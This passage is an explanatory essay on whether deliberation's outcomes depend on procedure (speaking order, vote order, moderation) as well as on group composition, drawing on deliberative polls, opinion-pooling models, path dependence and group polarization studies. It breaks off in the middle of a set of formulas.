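# How the procedure of deliberation, and not only who takes part, shapes the values groups converge on

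## Deliberative polls and the idea of considered values

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh the reasons for and against possible answers to a question. Juries deliberate, as do citizens' assemblies and other mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who meet to deliberate on a public question. Governments and researchers organize such discussions partly because most people have thought little about most public questions, and deliberating may show what they would think if they thought more. The group's final views may depend on who is in it, and also on the procedure, including who speaks first, whether people state a position at the outset, what the moderator does, and how the group decides.

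Suppose a city draws two groups of fifteen residents by lot, gives them the same facts, and asks both whether courts should send more burglars to prison. In the first group, everyone states a position at the start, and the group has to agree on a recommendation by the end of the day. In the second, a moderator asks for reasons on both sides before anyone takes a position, and each member fills in a private questionnaire at the end. The first group finishes in favor of more prison and the second against. With only thirty people, the difference could be luck. But if the pattern held across hundreds of groups, people who were alike on average and had the same facts would be reaching different conclusions under different rules. Anyone who claimed that one procedure brought out what residents really think and the other distorted it would have to say which was which, and on what grounds. Perhaps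 residents had no settled view for either procedure to bring out.

### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions (*What is Deliberative Polling®?*). The first, on rising crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes it from start to finish.

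The organizers drew a random sample from the electoral registers of forty parliamentary constituencies and interviewed 869 people in person, a response rate of 74 percent. The interview included the first questionnaire, which was mostly about crime policy. Only after the interview were people invited to spend a weekend in Manchester, with their expenses paid, a £50 payment and a chance of being on television. The 301 who came differed little from those who stayed at home, though they were slightly better informed. On several factual questions, they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the right answer.

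Before the weekend the participants received a booklet that set out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. In Manchester the organizers divided them at random into twenty small groups, each with a trained moderator. Over Saturday and Sunday they spent five and a half hours in these groups and another five questioning panels of experts and members of parliament from the three main parties. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) explain in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that moderators are meant to keep the discussion civil, encourage the shy, restrain the talkative, and make sure every major argument in the briefing is discussed. The groups decide only which questions to put to the panel, and do not vote on the issue or try to agree about it. At the end each person fills in the same questionnaire again, in private. In Manchester the average answer shifted by more than chance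 would explain on 35 of 52 questions.

Answers can shift between two surveys for reasons other than the deliberation. The news may have changed everyone's views over the same weeks, and answering a survey twice can change the answers too. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online deliberative polls run in collaboration with Meta in 2022 and 2023. They found that even among people who only filled in the two surveys, with no briefing or discussion, answers moved closer together. This is why researchers want a control group of people who answer the same questions at about the same times but do not deliberate. They subtract the change among the controls from the change among the participants. If support for a proposal rises from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 45 percent among controls, the event accounts for 10 of the participants' 15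 points.

The Manchester poll had no control group. In the two online polls, the organizers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or to a control group that only answered the surveys. Many polls in between used a separate random sample for comparison, which is close to a randomized control group, except that people who agree to deliberate for a weekend may differ from people who only answer a phone survey.

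Organizers can also give participants a third questionnaire when they arrive. Fishkin (2007) explains in *Deliberative polling* that the change from the first interview to the end of the event measures the effect of everything, including the weeks in which participants read the booklet and argued with their families. The change from arrival to the end measures only the effect of the weekend.

### The attitudes people would hold after unlimited reflection

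An ordinary poll records what people happen to think. In a deliberative poll, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab, the changes of opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, give this idea an exact form. Put a person's attitude to some policy on a scale from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favor) and call it $A$. Then let $A^*$ be the person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. They take $A^*$ to be the attitude that fits her own values and interests best. How appropriate her present attitude is for her depends on how near it lies to that point:

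$$\alpha = 1 - |A - A^*|$$

If a person's attitude toward sending more offenders to prison is 0.8, and her full-consideration attitude, $A^*$, is 0.5, her $\alpha$ is 0.7. If her attitude moves to 0.7 after a weekend of discussion, her $\alpha$ rises to 0.8. Fishkin, Luskin and their co-authors hold that good deliberation generally moves people toward $A^*$.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes $A^*$; their argument only requires assuming that it exists. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and a change of opinion is not enough. In their research review *Political Deliberation*, Myers and Mendelberg (2013) point out that manipulation by powerful people also changes opinions, and that someone who learns a great deal but keeps her original view has not failed.

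Learning and opinion change go together, which is indirect evidence that information changes opinions. In Manchester, on four of five groups of policy questions, participants who ended the weekend with every factual question right had moved further in the direction the whole sample was moving than those with none right, by roughly 8 to 10 percent of the scale. This is only a correlation, because nobody was randomly assigned to learn more, and people who pick up facts over a weekend may also pick up the prevailing mood of the experts.

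A second kind of evidence comes from Luskin, Sood and colleagues, who reason that if people in a discussion were mostly conforming, groups would routinely converge, drift toward the nearer extreme, and move toward the opinions of their better-off members. Weighing the merits would produce no such regular pattern. Across 21 deliberative polls they found little of any of the three, and they conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits. This counts against the cruder worries about peer pressure. But the test is for pressures inside the small groups, and a slant in something all the groups share, such as the booklet or the choice of experts, could shift every group the same way without showing up consistently in these measures.

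In their account of Manchester, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell make a more careful claim than the one in the Stanford lab's summary. They say only that participants came out better informed and more thoughtful than they went in, and they grant that opinion might reverse again if participants learned still more. A person who learns what prisons cost might come to favor more lenient sentences, then learn something about reoffending and favor harsher ones again. If opinion can reverse like this, the change over a first weekend is weak evidence of where it would eventually settle.

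Giving each person one $A^*$ per issue in the notation is also an assumption. "Unlimited reflection" has to follow some procedure, and if two procedures, each continued indefinitely, would lead the same person to different views, she has no single $A^*$ to approach. Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation by five properties: it is informed, balanced, conscientious (people listen and speak with respect), substantive (they judge arguments on the merits) and comprehensive. A great many sets of rules could satisfy all five, whether they have each member speak in turn at the start or forbid this.

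Fishkin and Luskin discuss a version of this problem in political philosophy. Theorists often ask what people would choose in some idealized situation. The most famous is John Rawls's "original position", where people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. In a footnote, Fishkin and Luskin observe that apparently trivial differences in how a theorist describes such a situation can lead to dramatically different principles. Their remedy is to describe the process only in outline and let real people complete it in an experiment. The theorist then doesn't have to guess what people would decide, but the organizer still has to choose an agenda, moderators and a rule about voting. Some of the arbitrariness that Fishkin and Luskin wanted to escape may therefore have moved from the description into the running of the event.

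Two ideas in ethics depend on a process of reflection. Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want after an idealized process of learning, thinking and growing. Some people hold that a moral theory, or a powerful AI, should follow that rather than what people want now. The best-known such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. Reflective endorsement means still holding a value after considering it and how one came to hold it. On some accounts, a value that passes this test is truly one's own. In both cases, the reflection has to happen in some particular way, with considerations taken in some order, alone or with others, and up to some stopping point.

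### What random assignment can measure

Experiments can test whether procedure makes a difference in practice if they vary the procedure. Most deliberative polls instead vary who is in each small group by assigning people at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of the people each participant talks with.

Random seating helps researchers tell whether people at a table persuade one another. If participants chose their own seats, friends would sit together, and friends tend to agree already. A researcher who found that conservatives at conservative tables became more conservative could not tell whether their neighbors had persuaded them or whether the same kind of person had picked that kind of table. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) used random seating at town hall meetings on the US budget, held on one day in nineteen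 cities, where nearly 3,000 people sat at tables of about ten. These were not deliberative polls, but the same logic applies. With tables that small, some were mostly liberal, some mostly conservative and some mixed, and they could be compared fairly because these differences arose by chance.

The standard calculation, which Esterling and his co-authors go on to refine, looks like this, leaving out an adjustment for the meeting place:

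$$O^1_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 O^0_i + \beta_2 H_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $O^0_i$ and $O^1_i$ are person $i$'s opinion before and after deliberation, $H_i$ is the average opinion that the others at the table held beforehand, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including noise in survey answers. The coefficient of interest is $\beta_2$. If it is 0.2, someone whose companions started one point further to the right ends up, on average, 0.2 points further to the right.

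Esterling and colleagues explain that the method identifies the effect of the companions but not of the arguments they made, because the arguments were not assigned at random. They arose during the discussion, and a receptive listener may have drawn out the arguments that seem to have persuaded her. The method also cannot isolate the effect of procedure, because every table followed the same rules. A $\beta_2$ near zero would mean that companions mattered little under those rules, but it would not show how other rules might have affected everyone.

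The same difficulty affects the deliberative poll as a whole. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell call it "one grand treatment", which includes the anticipation, the booklet, the small groups, the panels and the conversations in the bar. Because participants get all of it and controls get none, comparing the two groups shows that the treatment as a whole changed opinions, but not which part changed them.

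Eight American deliberative polls on electricity, with different samples and only partly overlapping panels, produced broadly similar results. This is good evidence that one charming expert or one loud participant does not drive the results. Because all eight followed the same basic design, however, they can be compared with each other but cannot show how other designs would affect the results. The uniformity is partly deliberate. Fishkin has directed or advised every one of these polls, and he holds a trademark on the name to ensure that any event using it meets certain standards.

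Researchers can separate the effects of a deliberative poll's parts by giving different participants different parts. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, did this in New Haven, Connecticut, with two local issues. Half the participants discussed the airport first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the other half discussed them in reverse order. Participants were surveyed between the sessions, when everyone had received the same invitation and booklet but only half had discussed each issue. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, reports that opinion on revenue sharing had moved sharply among those who had discussed it and not at all among the rest, so the booklet alone did not cause the change. The sessions combined small-group discussion with expert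 answers, however, and this comparison does not separate their effects. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022) compared deliberation with information alone and also found that deliberation produced the effects.

In 2005 Fishkin and Luskin's list of open questions included how much the moderators and the confidentiality of the final questionnaire matter. Their side of the debate accepts that procedure matters. Luskin, Sood and colleagues expect more conformity from designs that push a group toward a joint decision or let people announce their conclusions along the way, and they suggest experiments that vary such features one at a time. But they deny that all procedures have an equal claim to reveal what people would think on full consideration.

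### Policy opinions and values

Most of these experiments measure opinions about policy, which combine factual beliefs with values. Whether somebody wants more offenders in prison depends partly on what she believes about the cost of prison, whether it deters crime, and whether people come out worse than they went in. It also depends on values, such as how much weight she gives to retribution, the safety of strangers, or the offender's prospects. People can therefore disagree about a policy despite having identical values, because one of them has the facts wrong, or support the same policy despite having opposed values.

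A change of opinion does not by itself show whether people's values or their factual beliefs changed. In Manchester, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. Over the same weeks, the share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent. Quite possibly nobody's values changed, and participants saw that a policy they had favored was already in place and crime was rising anyway. The same problem arises with questions that seem to be more about values. The Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that at a Europe-wide deliberative poll in 2009, the share of participants who wanted to fight climate change by every available means, even at a cost to the economy, rose from 49 to 61 percent. Part of that rise could be due to revised guesses about how large the cost would be.

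Some shifts are harder to explain by facts. The Manchester participants became more willing to risk letting the guilty go free in order to avoid convicting the innocent. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell suspect that this was partly due to framing, since some of the experts had asked people to imagine themselves wrongly accused. Such a prompt need not supply any information. It might remind people of something they had always cared about or make them care about it more, and the survey results don't show which happened. The organizers asked about underlying values only once, before the event, because they expected little change in the answers.

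That gap affects the full-consideration ideal, which defines $A^*$ as the attitude that best fits a person's values and interests. If a weekend of deliberation changes someone's values, $A^*$ could be the attitude that fits their old values or the one that fits their new values, and the definition gives no way to choose. Luskin, Sood and colleagues say that participants may come to see their values more clearly. In that case, participants would be discovering values they already held, and $A^*$ would stay the same. That may often be right, but researchers cannot test it with a poll that measures values only once.

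## What it means for an outcome to depend on procedure

Suppose the two groups of residents really did finish on opposite sides of the burglary question. The rules might be responsible, but so might the people, or something that only one group knew. To keep the possible causes apart, it helps to write the outcome of a discussion as a function of what goes into it:

$$Y = f(C, Q, I, P) + \varepsilon$$

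$Y$ is the outcome, such as the members' average answer on a final private questionnaire. $C$ is the group's composition, meaning its size and its members' prior opinions and demographic traits. $Q$ is the question, and $I$ is the information available to the group, such as the booklet and the experts it can call on. $P$ is the procedure, which covers the opening instructions, speaking order, discussion rules, moderation, agenda order and decision rule. $\varepsilon$ is chance. A similar group discussing the same question under the same rules might reach a slightly different answer because someone thought of a good example that never came up in the first group.

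A composition effect is the change in $Y$ when only $C$ changes, and a procedure effect is the change in $Y$ when only $P$ changes. The larger the procedure effects, the more procedure-sensitive the outcome. The two can also interact, so that how much composition matters depends on the procedure. In the made-up figures below, each number is the average final support for sending more burglars to prison, on a scale from 0 to 10, across enough groups that chance differences mostly cancel out.

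| Procedure | Groups that start out harsh | Groups that start out lenient | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members state positions at the start | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Members give reasons on both sides first | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The composition effect is 6 points under one procedure and 2 under the other, so the interaction is 4 points. Switching procedures moves every group by 2 points, but harsh and lenient groups move in opposite directions. If half the groups start out harsh and half lenient, the overall average is therefore 5 under both procedures, and a researcher who compared only those averages would wrongly report that procedure made no difference. With figures like these, it also makes little sense to ask what share of the outcome is due to the people and what share to the procedure, because the size of the composition effect depends on the procedure.

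### Agreement within a group and between groups

Agreement within a group does not by itself show that the group has found the answer. Another group, or the same people under a different procedure, might have agreed on something else. A simple model shows how this can happen.

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the model in 1974 to describe how a committee might pool its members' opinions. Each member's opinion is a number, and in every round each member replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including her own. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write this as

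$$p(t) = T\,p(t-1)$$

where $p(t)$ lists the opinions after round $t$, and each row of the table $T$ holds the weights that one member puts on everybody, which add up to 1. The members end up in agreement as long as each of them can influence every other, directly or through others, and a mild technical condition stops opinions from cycling forever.

Take three people who start at 2, 5 and 8. If each puts a third of the weight on everyone, they agree on 5 after one round. Now suppose that the person at 2 chairs the meeting and the others speak only to the chair. The chair puts half the weight on her own opinion and a quarter on each of the others', while the other two split their weight evenly between the chair's opinion and their own:

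$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one round the three stand at 4.25, 3.5 and 5. After two they stand at 4.25, 3.875 and 4.625, and the gap between the last two keeps halving until everyone is at 4.25. The end point is always a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights measure each person's influence. Here the chair has half the influence and the others have a quarter each:

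$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(5) + \tfrac{1}{4}(8) = 4.25$$

If the person at 8 takes the chair instead, the group agrees on 5.75.

These could be three separate rooms, each with its own trio of people at 2, 5 and 8. Before the discussion, the people in each room disagree, but the same three opinions are present in every room. Afterward, everyone in a room agrees, but each room has settled on a different value. Someone who sees only her own room can't tell that the others ended up elsewhere. If instead nobody changes her mind, the average in every room stays at 5, but no room has converged.

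Quick agreement is also poor evidence that a group is right. Golub and Jackson study large groups whose members start with independent, noisy estimates of some true value. They find that how fast a group converges is unrelated to whether it converges on the truth. The group converges on the truth only if the most influential member's share of influence shrinks toward zero as the group grows. Even if a question about values has a true answer, a consensus that depends mainly on who chaired the discussion is poor evidence of what that answer is.

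The model doesn't specify where the weights come from. The same $T$ describes two members who defer to the third because she is a retired judge, which is an effect of composition, and two who defer because the rules route everything through her, which is an effect of procedure. The model is also a crude picture of how people think. Its members never adjust for hearing the same information several times, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, such averaging is typically not well-founded as rational learning. Goyal and colleagues found that deliberators' answers became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions in the 2022 online poll, which is hard to reconcile with people simply averaging.

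*Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) presents a variant of the model in which the weights depend only on procedure. Members who regard each other as equally reliable speak one after another, and each time someone speaks, every listener moves halfway toward her opinion. Suppose the people at 2, 5 and 8 speak in that order. When the second speaker's turn comes, she has already moved from 5 to 3.5, so half of the opinion she states comes from the first speaker. Over repeated rounds, the three starting opinions get weights in the ratio 4:2:1, and the group settles at about 3.7. In the opposite order, it settles at about 6.3. The people and their trust in each other are the same in both cases, so the whole gap of 2.6 points is due to procedure.

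In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy ran a similar simulation with groups of 3 to 99 members who ranked three options. On average, speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to the speaker's original one by about 22 percent of the greatest possible distance. Having the most social influence in the group brought it closer by only about 2 percent. The effect of speaking first also depended on how much weight the other members gave the speaker: it was zero when they gave none and about 47 percent when they gave the maximum.

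These figures depend on how readily the simulated members defer to others. On the same measure, when none of them gave anyone else more weight than themselves, the advantage of speaking first fell to about 5 percent. The simulated members also don't exchange reasons, which is supposed to be most of deliberation. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad looked for established experimental evidence of the effect but found only anecdotes and some hints from research on company boards. The simulations show that speaking order can matter even when nobody reasons badly, but not how much it matters among real people.

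### Opposite verdicts from the same opinions

People's opinions change in those models, but a group can also reach opposite verdicts without anyone changing her mind, as the philosopher Christian List (2004) showed in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. List's groups decide on several connected propositions one at a time, and their earlier decisions constrain later ones. The outcome can be path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of the steps even when the steps themselves are the same.

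Say a committee of three is considering whether to ban some practice in farming. Its members hold these views:

| | The practice causes serious suffering | If it does, it should be banned | It should be banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's views cannot all be true together, even though each member is consistent. B thinks the animals suffer but that this doesn't justify a ban, and C thinks suffering would justify a ban but doubts there is much of it.

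If the committee votes on the two premises first, it accepts both and must therefore ban the practice, although two of the three members oppose a ban. If it votes on the ban first, the ban fails and the practice stays legal. The committee must then also reject whichever premise it considers last. If that is the suffering question, it must record that the practice does not cause serious suffering, which two of its members believe is false. Of the six possible orders, the two that leave the ban until last lead to a ban and the other four do not.

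The order of votes can even override a unanimous view. In List's 2002 version of the paper, three members of a government each want to raise spending on a different pair of budgets from education, health care and defense. All three oppose a tax increase, and all agree that raising all three budgets would require one. If they vote on the budgets first, each increase passes by two votes to one, and they have to accept a tax increase that none of them wants.

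List proves that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if the decision-maker's initial views conflict over it, meaning that some of the propositions it is inclined to accept imply the proposition and others imply its negation. Order makes no difference at all only if the initial views are consistent and include everything under discussion that follows from them. The decision-maker can be a group or one person, so the result also bears on idealized reflection. A person can in principle avoid this path dependence by being fully rational, but a group of fully rational people may still be subject to it. List shows that no rule that combines members' views one proposition at a time can treat all members equally, always settle every question, and avoid path dependence for every possible set of views.

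A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of those demands. It could require unanimity, and often decide nothing, or let one member decide. Majority voting also gives consistent results if the members' views happen to allow them to be lined up so that, on every proposition, those in favor are all at one end and those against are all at the other. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. A would have to be next to B, because they agree on the suffering question, and next to C, because they agree on the conditional one. That would put A, the only supporter of the ban, between two opponents.

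Discussion might bring a group closer to such a pattern by getting people to agree on what they disagree about. In simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, preferences often moved closer to a comparable pattern, but when they did, early speakers tended to have more influence. The group's coherence might then depend partly on who spoke first.

How far these results apply depends on whether the group has to honor its earlier decisions. Courts bound by precedent often have to, as do governments that would lose credibility by reversing themselves. The results apply less to a committee that can reopen its first vote when the third conflicts with earlier decisions, though it needs a way to choose which decision to reopen.

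The order of the votes determined whether the practice was banned, but a private questionnaire at the end would show no effect of procedure, because nobody on the committee changed her mind. Anyone making a claim about procedure therefore has to specify whether the outcome is the group's verdict or its members' opinions.

### Which features of a procedure are arbitrary

An outcome that depends on procedure may seem to depend on something arbitrary. A procedural feature is arbitrary if the participants would not count it as a reason for or against any answer.

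Speaking order is clearly arbitrary. If the organizers drew names from a hat, nobody would think the person drawn first was more likely to be right about burglary. A time limit is arbitrary too, because someone else's booking of the room for four o'clock has no bearing on prison policy. A rule that members must give reasons is harder to classify. On this definition it is just as arbitrary as the order of names, because having had to give reasons is not an argument for or against more prison. Yet participants might well have more confidence in an answer they reached under that rule.

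Whether the effect of an arbitrary feature is a distortion therefore depends on how the effect comes about. Neblo argues in *Change for the Better?* that, for deliberation in general, we have no grounds for thinking opinions have changed for the better unless they changed through something like the exchange of reasons, as opposed to social power or conformity. One of his examples is racial hostility. If having to reason in public filters it out, hostile participants should move toward the others, who should stay roughly where they are. If people are only accommodating each other, both sides should move toward the middle, and Neblo points out that non-racists moving closer to racist views would be no improvement.

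Requiring a group to justify its decisions may also protect it from irrelevant influences, such as anchors. An anchor is a number that people encounter early and then stay too close to, even when it has nothing to do with the question. *The anchoring-bias in groups* reports three experiments on groups deciding numerical issues. Anchors swayed cooperative groups, but less so when the experimenters held the groups accountable for how they reached their decisions. If a requirement to give reasons changed a group's answer in this way, most people would call the change a correction.

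Speaking order and time limits can also affect the outcome by changing which reasons the group hears. If the meeting ends before the last two people have spoken, the group may never hear an argument that all its members would have thought important. Another half hour might have fixed this. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, by contrast, the order matters even though everyone hears everyone, so more time would not help.

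A briefing that omits an argument changes the information available to the group, so by the definitions above its effect is not a procedure effect. The omission itself doesn't support any answer, but the missing argument does, and a group that never considered it has a weaker claim to have thought the question through. Neblo doubts that any briefing is complete and balanced enough to serve as a neutral standard, because even a balanced one rests on assumptions about what the problem is and what could solve it. He reports that in one study, participants rejected the organizers' framing of the problem and came up with a better policy than any on offer.

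When two procedures lead to different answers, researchers could roughly test whether the difference arose because people heard different arguments. They could give each group the arguments that came up only in the other, then ask everyone again. If the difference disappears, the procedures differed in which arguments they brought out, and one can ask which procedure brought out more of the relevant ones. If the difference remains, something else is probably responsible, such as the influence of an early speaker. The test is imperfect because people may cling to a position they have already taken, but that would also be a form of path dependence.

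### Isolating a procedure effect

The best practical way to test whether an outcome depends on procedure is to assign people to groups at random and then assign the groups to procedures at random. Running the same group twice under different rules would be ideal, but the members would remember the first discussion. All the groups get the same question and booklet, each moderator runs groups under both procedures, and everyone fills in the same private questionnaire before and after the discussion. To also measure how procedure interacts with composition, a researcher has to vary composition on purpose, for instance by making some groups like-minded and others mixed. An experiment in Geneva took the basic approach of varying the rules of discussion between groups.

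The experiment needs many groups, and large ones are no substitute. People who sat through the same discussion tend to give similar answers afterward, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, and Neblo uses statistical methods that allow for this. A standard formula shows how much it can matter. If $n$ people sit in groups of $m$, and the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

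$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 300 people in twenty groups of fifteen and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to 125. With only one group per procedure, nobody can separate the effect of the rules from the luck of the particular discussion, however many people are in the room.

Other faults can produce a difference that looks like a procedure effect. If one procedure is so tedious that impatient people leave, the remaining groups will differ in composition, even though people were assigned at random. If one gifted moderator handles all the groups under one procedure, her skill will look like an effect of the rules. An expert who happens to visit only half the groups causes a similar problem, because those groups then have different information. And a researcher who tries a new procedure without a comparison group may credit it with the narrowing of answers that tends to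 happen when people simply take a survey twice.

The way researchers ask for the final answer can also mislead them. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) describes framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how a problem is presented or how their preferences are elicited. If one questionnaire mentions "protecting the public" and the other "locking people up", the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the discussion. A public vote can also hide what people think. In the farming committee, B could stop the ban under the premises-first order by voting "no" on whether the practice causes serious suffering, even though she believes it does. Anyone who read only the record of votes would think the discussion had changed her mind.

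## How much it matters who is in the group

The best-known claim about composition is that people who lean the same way push one another further in that direction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that deliberation usually has this effect. For example, opponents of the minimum wage become more opposed after talking to each other, and mild supporters of gun control become enthusiastic. He uses "law" to mean a statistical regularity with exceptions. If the pattern holds widely, anyone who knows which way a group's members lean can predict how their views will shift, without knowing the rules of discussion.

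The idea grew out of experiments on risk that J. A. F. Stoner began as a student at MIT. Groups of male graduate students considered twelve dilemmas, such as how sound a new company had to be before a man with a secure lifetime job should leave to join it. Each student answered alone, then the group had to agree on an answer, and then each student answered privately again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had chosen alone. Of the private opinions, 39 percent moved toward risk, 16 percent toward caution, and the rest did not change. Other researchers then found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. In both cases, groups moved further toward the side they had started on, and moved most when their starting position was extreme.

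The private answers are better evidence of persuasion than the agreed ones, because a group that has to be unanimous may give in to its most stubborn members, who often have the most extreme views.

### Why like-minded groups might move outward

One explanation is that like-minded people mostly bring arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose five people favor harsher sentences, and each knows three arguments for them and one against. If no two people know the same argument, then after sharing them everyone will know fifteen arguments for harsher sentences and five against. The difference has grown from two to ten, so a person who treats each argument as a separate piece of evidence should be more convinced than before. If all five had known the same four arguments, they would have learned nothing new and their views should not change. This fits Sunstein's observation that views based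 on a great deal of thought shift least.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think of themselves as fairly bold, for example, or a bit more committed to a cause than most. When they hear what the others think, some discover that they are less bold than they supposed, and they move to a bolder position. Conformity, by contrast, would draw people toward the group's average and leave that average roughly where it was. In experiments on risky choices, learning the others' positions without discussion produced a shift about half as large as discussion did. That doesn't prove that people are protecting their image, because they might reasonably treat other people's opinions as evidence.

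The two explanations suggest different remedies. Hiding people's positions should weaken social comparison, and a balanced briefing should supply missing arguments, but neither should address the other problem. On either explanation, how strongly a like-minded group polarizes should depend on more than who its members are.

The explanations also differ on where the movement would end. Sunstein speculated that a group that met every month would become more extreme each time, but he knew of no study that had tested this and no good account of why groups stop. If groups moved only because members heard arguments that were new to them, the movement should stop once everyone had heard everything the others knew. Social comparison has no such limit, because each shift creates a new average for members to try to stay slightly ahead of.

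Mixed groups behave differently, as expected. When experimenters combined two opposed trios into groups of six, members moved toward the middle. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies, such as capital punishment. Sunstein also describes an exception to the law of group polarization that doesn't depend on who is in the group. In a study of jury awards, deliberation raised high punitive damages awards, as the law predicts, but it also raised low ones. Most law students in a follow-up agreed that it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. On such questions, a group may move in the direction that is easier to defend aloud, whichever way its members lean.

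### Colorado and the federal courts

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment in Colorado that tested the law on political questions. The sixty-three participants formed five groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Most groups had six people. To make the groups like-minded, the researchers sent home anyone in Boulder who liked the Republican vice president, Dick Cheney, and anyone in Colorado Springs who disliked him (Sunstein, 2009, *Going to Extremes*). They did not screen people on the three questions for discussion, which were whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practice affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously, talked for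 fifteen minutes, tried to reach a group verdict, and recorded their opinions anonymously again.

In almost every group, members finished with more extreme views. The liberals became more liberal on all three questions and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within groups converged, and the gap between the cities widened, although some Boulder groups had started fairly close to some Colorado Springs groups. Most of the conservatives began neutral on the climate treaty and ended strongly opposed, which is curious because they had hardly any initial lean to amplify. Perhaps they knew more conservative arguments than liberal ones before they had made up their minds, or perhaps they worked out together what people like them ought to think.

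The experiment had only ten groups, all with the same rules and none of them mixed. It therefore can't show how a Boulder resident's views would have shifted among different people, or whether the groups would have polarized as much if nobody had asked them for a verdict.

American courts of appeals assign judges to panels of three at random, which makes it possible to compare like-minded groups with mixed ones. Sunstein and his colleagues collected tens of thousands of judges' votes, mostly in politically contested areas of law. In the areas where party made a difference, judges appointed by Democratic presidents cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than judges appointed by Republican presidents. The gap was 34 points between Democratic appointees on all-Democratic panels and Republican appointees on all-Republican panels. The makeup of the panel did not affect votes on abortion,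 capital punishment or national security, which Sunstein attributes to the strength of the judges' convictions.

Judges were assigned to panels at random, so this is good evidence that colleagues affect how judges vote, but it is weaker evidence that like-minded judges go to extremes. The same gap would appear if judges on one-party panels voted as they would alone and judges on mixed panels moderated their votes. The figures on gay rights are also very uneven. Republican appointees voted in favor 16 percent of the time overall and 14 percent on all-Republican panels, while Democratic appointees went from 57 percent overall to 100 percent on all-Democratic panels. These are also public votes, so a judge may have gone along with two colleagues without being persuaded.

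### Random groups in deliberative polls

Studies of randomly assigned groups in deliberative polls have found much weaker effects. In *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?*, Farrar, Green and colleagues (2009) ran three experiments during polls in 2004 and 2005, with 330 groups of about ten people, to test whether a person's opinions at the end of the day depended on what her companions had thought at the start. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* reports that the 3,128 participants came from 25 states and spent half the day on economics and half on national security. Companions' opinions made a detectable difference on 4 of 34 questions. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results, so a few of these effects may be real, but there is no sign of a general effect.

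The later two experiments, with about 2,400 people in total, also randomly varied the size of the groups, whether members learned each other's survey answers, and whether moderators took an active or a passive role. According to J-PAL, none of these changes in procedure affected individual opinions. This challenges the view that procedure matters a great deal. The disclosure result is especially relevant because social comparison works through learning what others think, yet learning the other members' answers apparently did not change people's opinions.

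If the average effect of zero hid opposite movements, as in the earlier example of harsh and lenient groups, companions' opinions should have mattered a lot in the groups that disclosed them, and some of that should have shown up in the results on composition. A more serious limitation is the narrow range of procedures. Every group had a moderator, a briefing and a private questionnaire, and no group had to reach a decision. The difference between an active and a passive moderator may be smaller than the difference between a passive moderator and none, and seeing somebody's survey answer is a milder influence than hearing her defend a position she has publicly taken. J-PAL also reports no margins of error for these comparisons, so the results may not rule out modest effects.

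Luskin and colleagues took a different approach in the study of 21 deliberative polls mentioned earlier. Instead of comparing people who had different companions, they tracked each group's opinions from before to after. Every pairing of a group with an issue counts as one case, and with 372 groups and 139 issues they had 2,601 cases. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three measures for each case:

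$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Homogenization} &= s_1 - s_2 \\
\text{Polarization} &= (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1)\,S \\
\text{Domination} &= (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1)\,R
\end{aligned}
$$

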